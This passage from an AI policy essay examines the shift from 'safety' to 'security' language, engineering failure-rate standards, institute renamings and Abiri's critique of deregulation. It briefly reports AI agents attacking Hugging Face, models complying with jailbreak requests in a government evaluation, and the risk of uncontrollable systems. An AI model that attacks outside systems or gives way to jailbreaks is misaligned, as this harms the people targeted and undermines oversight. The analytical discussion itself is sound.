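Khlaaf and Myers West use nuclear power as their model. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people normally accept. He made this proposal during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry with another country does not by itself prevent a country from setting limits.

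Their main example of a loosened term is the "safety case". Traditionally this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers now apply the term to general claims, for example that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining "catastrophe" or giving a numerical limit. Testing a model's general abilities doesn't show that it can safely choose military targets, any more than testing an engine shows that a particular aircraft can fly.

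Engineers also have a scale for how often a safeguard may fail when someone needs it. At the strictest level it may fail at most once in 10,000 times, and at the loosest up to once in 10. The American models in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, which complied with 8 per cent of jailbreaking requests, would only just meet the loosest level. The comparison is rough, because the testers chose difficult requests, but it indicates how much less reliable AI safeguards are than those on critical equipment.

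Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is weaker on whether security language lowers the standard. By their own account, the loosening began under the name "AI safety", so keeping that name would not have prevented it. Armed forces also have strict safety standards, which Khlaaf and Myers West want to preserve. And they treated the idea of models acting on their own as speculative, which is much harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the incidents of 2026 also support them, because the faulty set-up of Anthropic's test machines was the sort of hazard that ordinary safety engineering is meant to find.

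Under Trump's order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides in secret which models count as highly capable, so the public has no part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. But neither this order nor Biden's set a level of danger above which a company must withhold a model, so Trump's order did not lower such a limit. The case better supports the narrower claim that security agencies are unlikely to set one through open debate.

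### The case for giving up the word "safety"

Khlaaf and Myers West want to return "safety" to its engineering meaning. Someone could accept their complaint about confusion but conclude that governments were right to drop the word.

The label "safety" covered kinds of work with little in common. A government needs biologists and some secrecy to test whether a model helps someone grow a virus, but it needs data about tenants and results that the public can check to test whether tenant-screening software is biased. Because both were called "safety", people who distrusted one had a reason to distrust the other. In the United States, where some Republicans associated the word with censorship, a dispute over misinformation could harm research on biological weapons. Defence against attack has support in nearly every party, so work on the most serious misuse may keep its support more easily if it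 is called "security".

Some of the evidence supports this. NIST may have protected its partners' existing work by removing "AI safety" from their terms, and AISI took on more work after it was renamed. In 2026, the G7 returned to the subject of weapons and cyberattacks in a section headed "Promoting Secure AI", which did not use the word "safety".

CAISI later gained little money from its new name, and the White House still halted its published assessments. It might have fared even worse with "safety" in its name, but that can't be tested. Canada, Japan and South Korea kept the word and their institutes survived, with Canada's receiving new money. This suggests that the word was a political liability mainly in Washington.

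The best objection is that security language gives firmer support only to work on what the current government regards as a security threat. Loss of control counts as one in Britain but not in Trump's June order. "Security" isn't a clear term either, since Carvão and colleagues had a lot of trouble separating safety from national security. Splitting the old label would also have been easier to defend if Britain or the United States had given the work on bias a strong office of its own, but neither did.

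### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Security can also be an argument for keeping rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed in developing AI is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He traces this reasoning back to 2022, before the Bletchley summit. He also sees a milder form of it in China, where regulators dropped a licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023 but kept strict controls on content. Abiri says the belief depends on three assumptions:

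- A country that gains a lead by moving faster can keep it.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Being first brings more security than hasty, poorly supervised deployment takes away.

He disputes the idea of a lasting lead, citing ratings from a website where users compare the answers of AI models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though American private investment in AI in 2024 was almost twelve times China's. Discoveries spread because companies release many models openly, researchers change jobs, and developers find cheaper methods.

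Abiri's argument about the cost of rules relies partly on research into environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness, though AI rules could have different effects. He disputes the third assumption by arguing that a country without safeguards becomes more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody can control.

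The figures on the shrinking lead are weak evidence about hacking ability, because users' preferences between chatbots are a poor measure of it. CAISI's evaluation found DeepSeek especially far behind in cyber tasks. Even a short lead can be valuable if it gives defenders time to repair their systems. But defenders benefit only if the developer shares the model with them before release, so voluntary access may not be enough. The value of a lead is therefore not in itself a reason to drop oversight.

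The American reporting duty is the strongest example for Abiri's argument. A quarterly report would hardly have slowed a large company, and officials wanted the information for national defence, so the United States would have benefited from the duty whatever China did. A rule that held back powerful models for a year would be harder to defend on these grounds, because a rival might use the time to catch up. A government might accept such a rule only if others did the same.

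Abiri's reasoning also gives little support to rules that would protect a job applicant from rejection by biased software, since such a rejection threatens no country's security. Anyone who defends AI rules only as a means to national security will address much the same risks as the governments that renamed their institutes.
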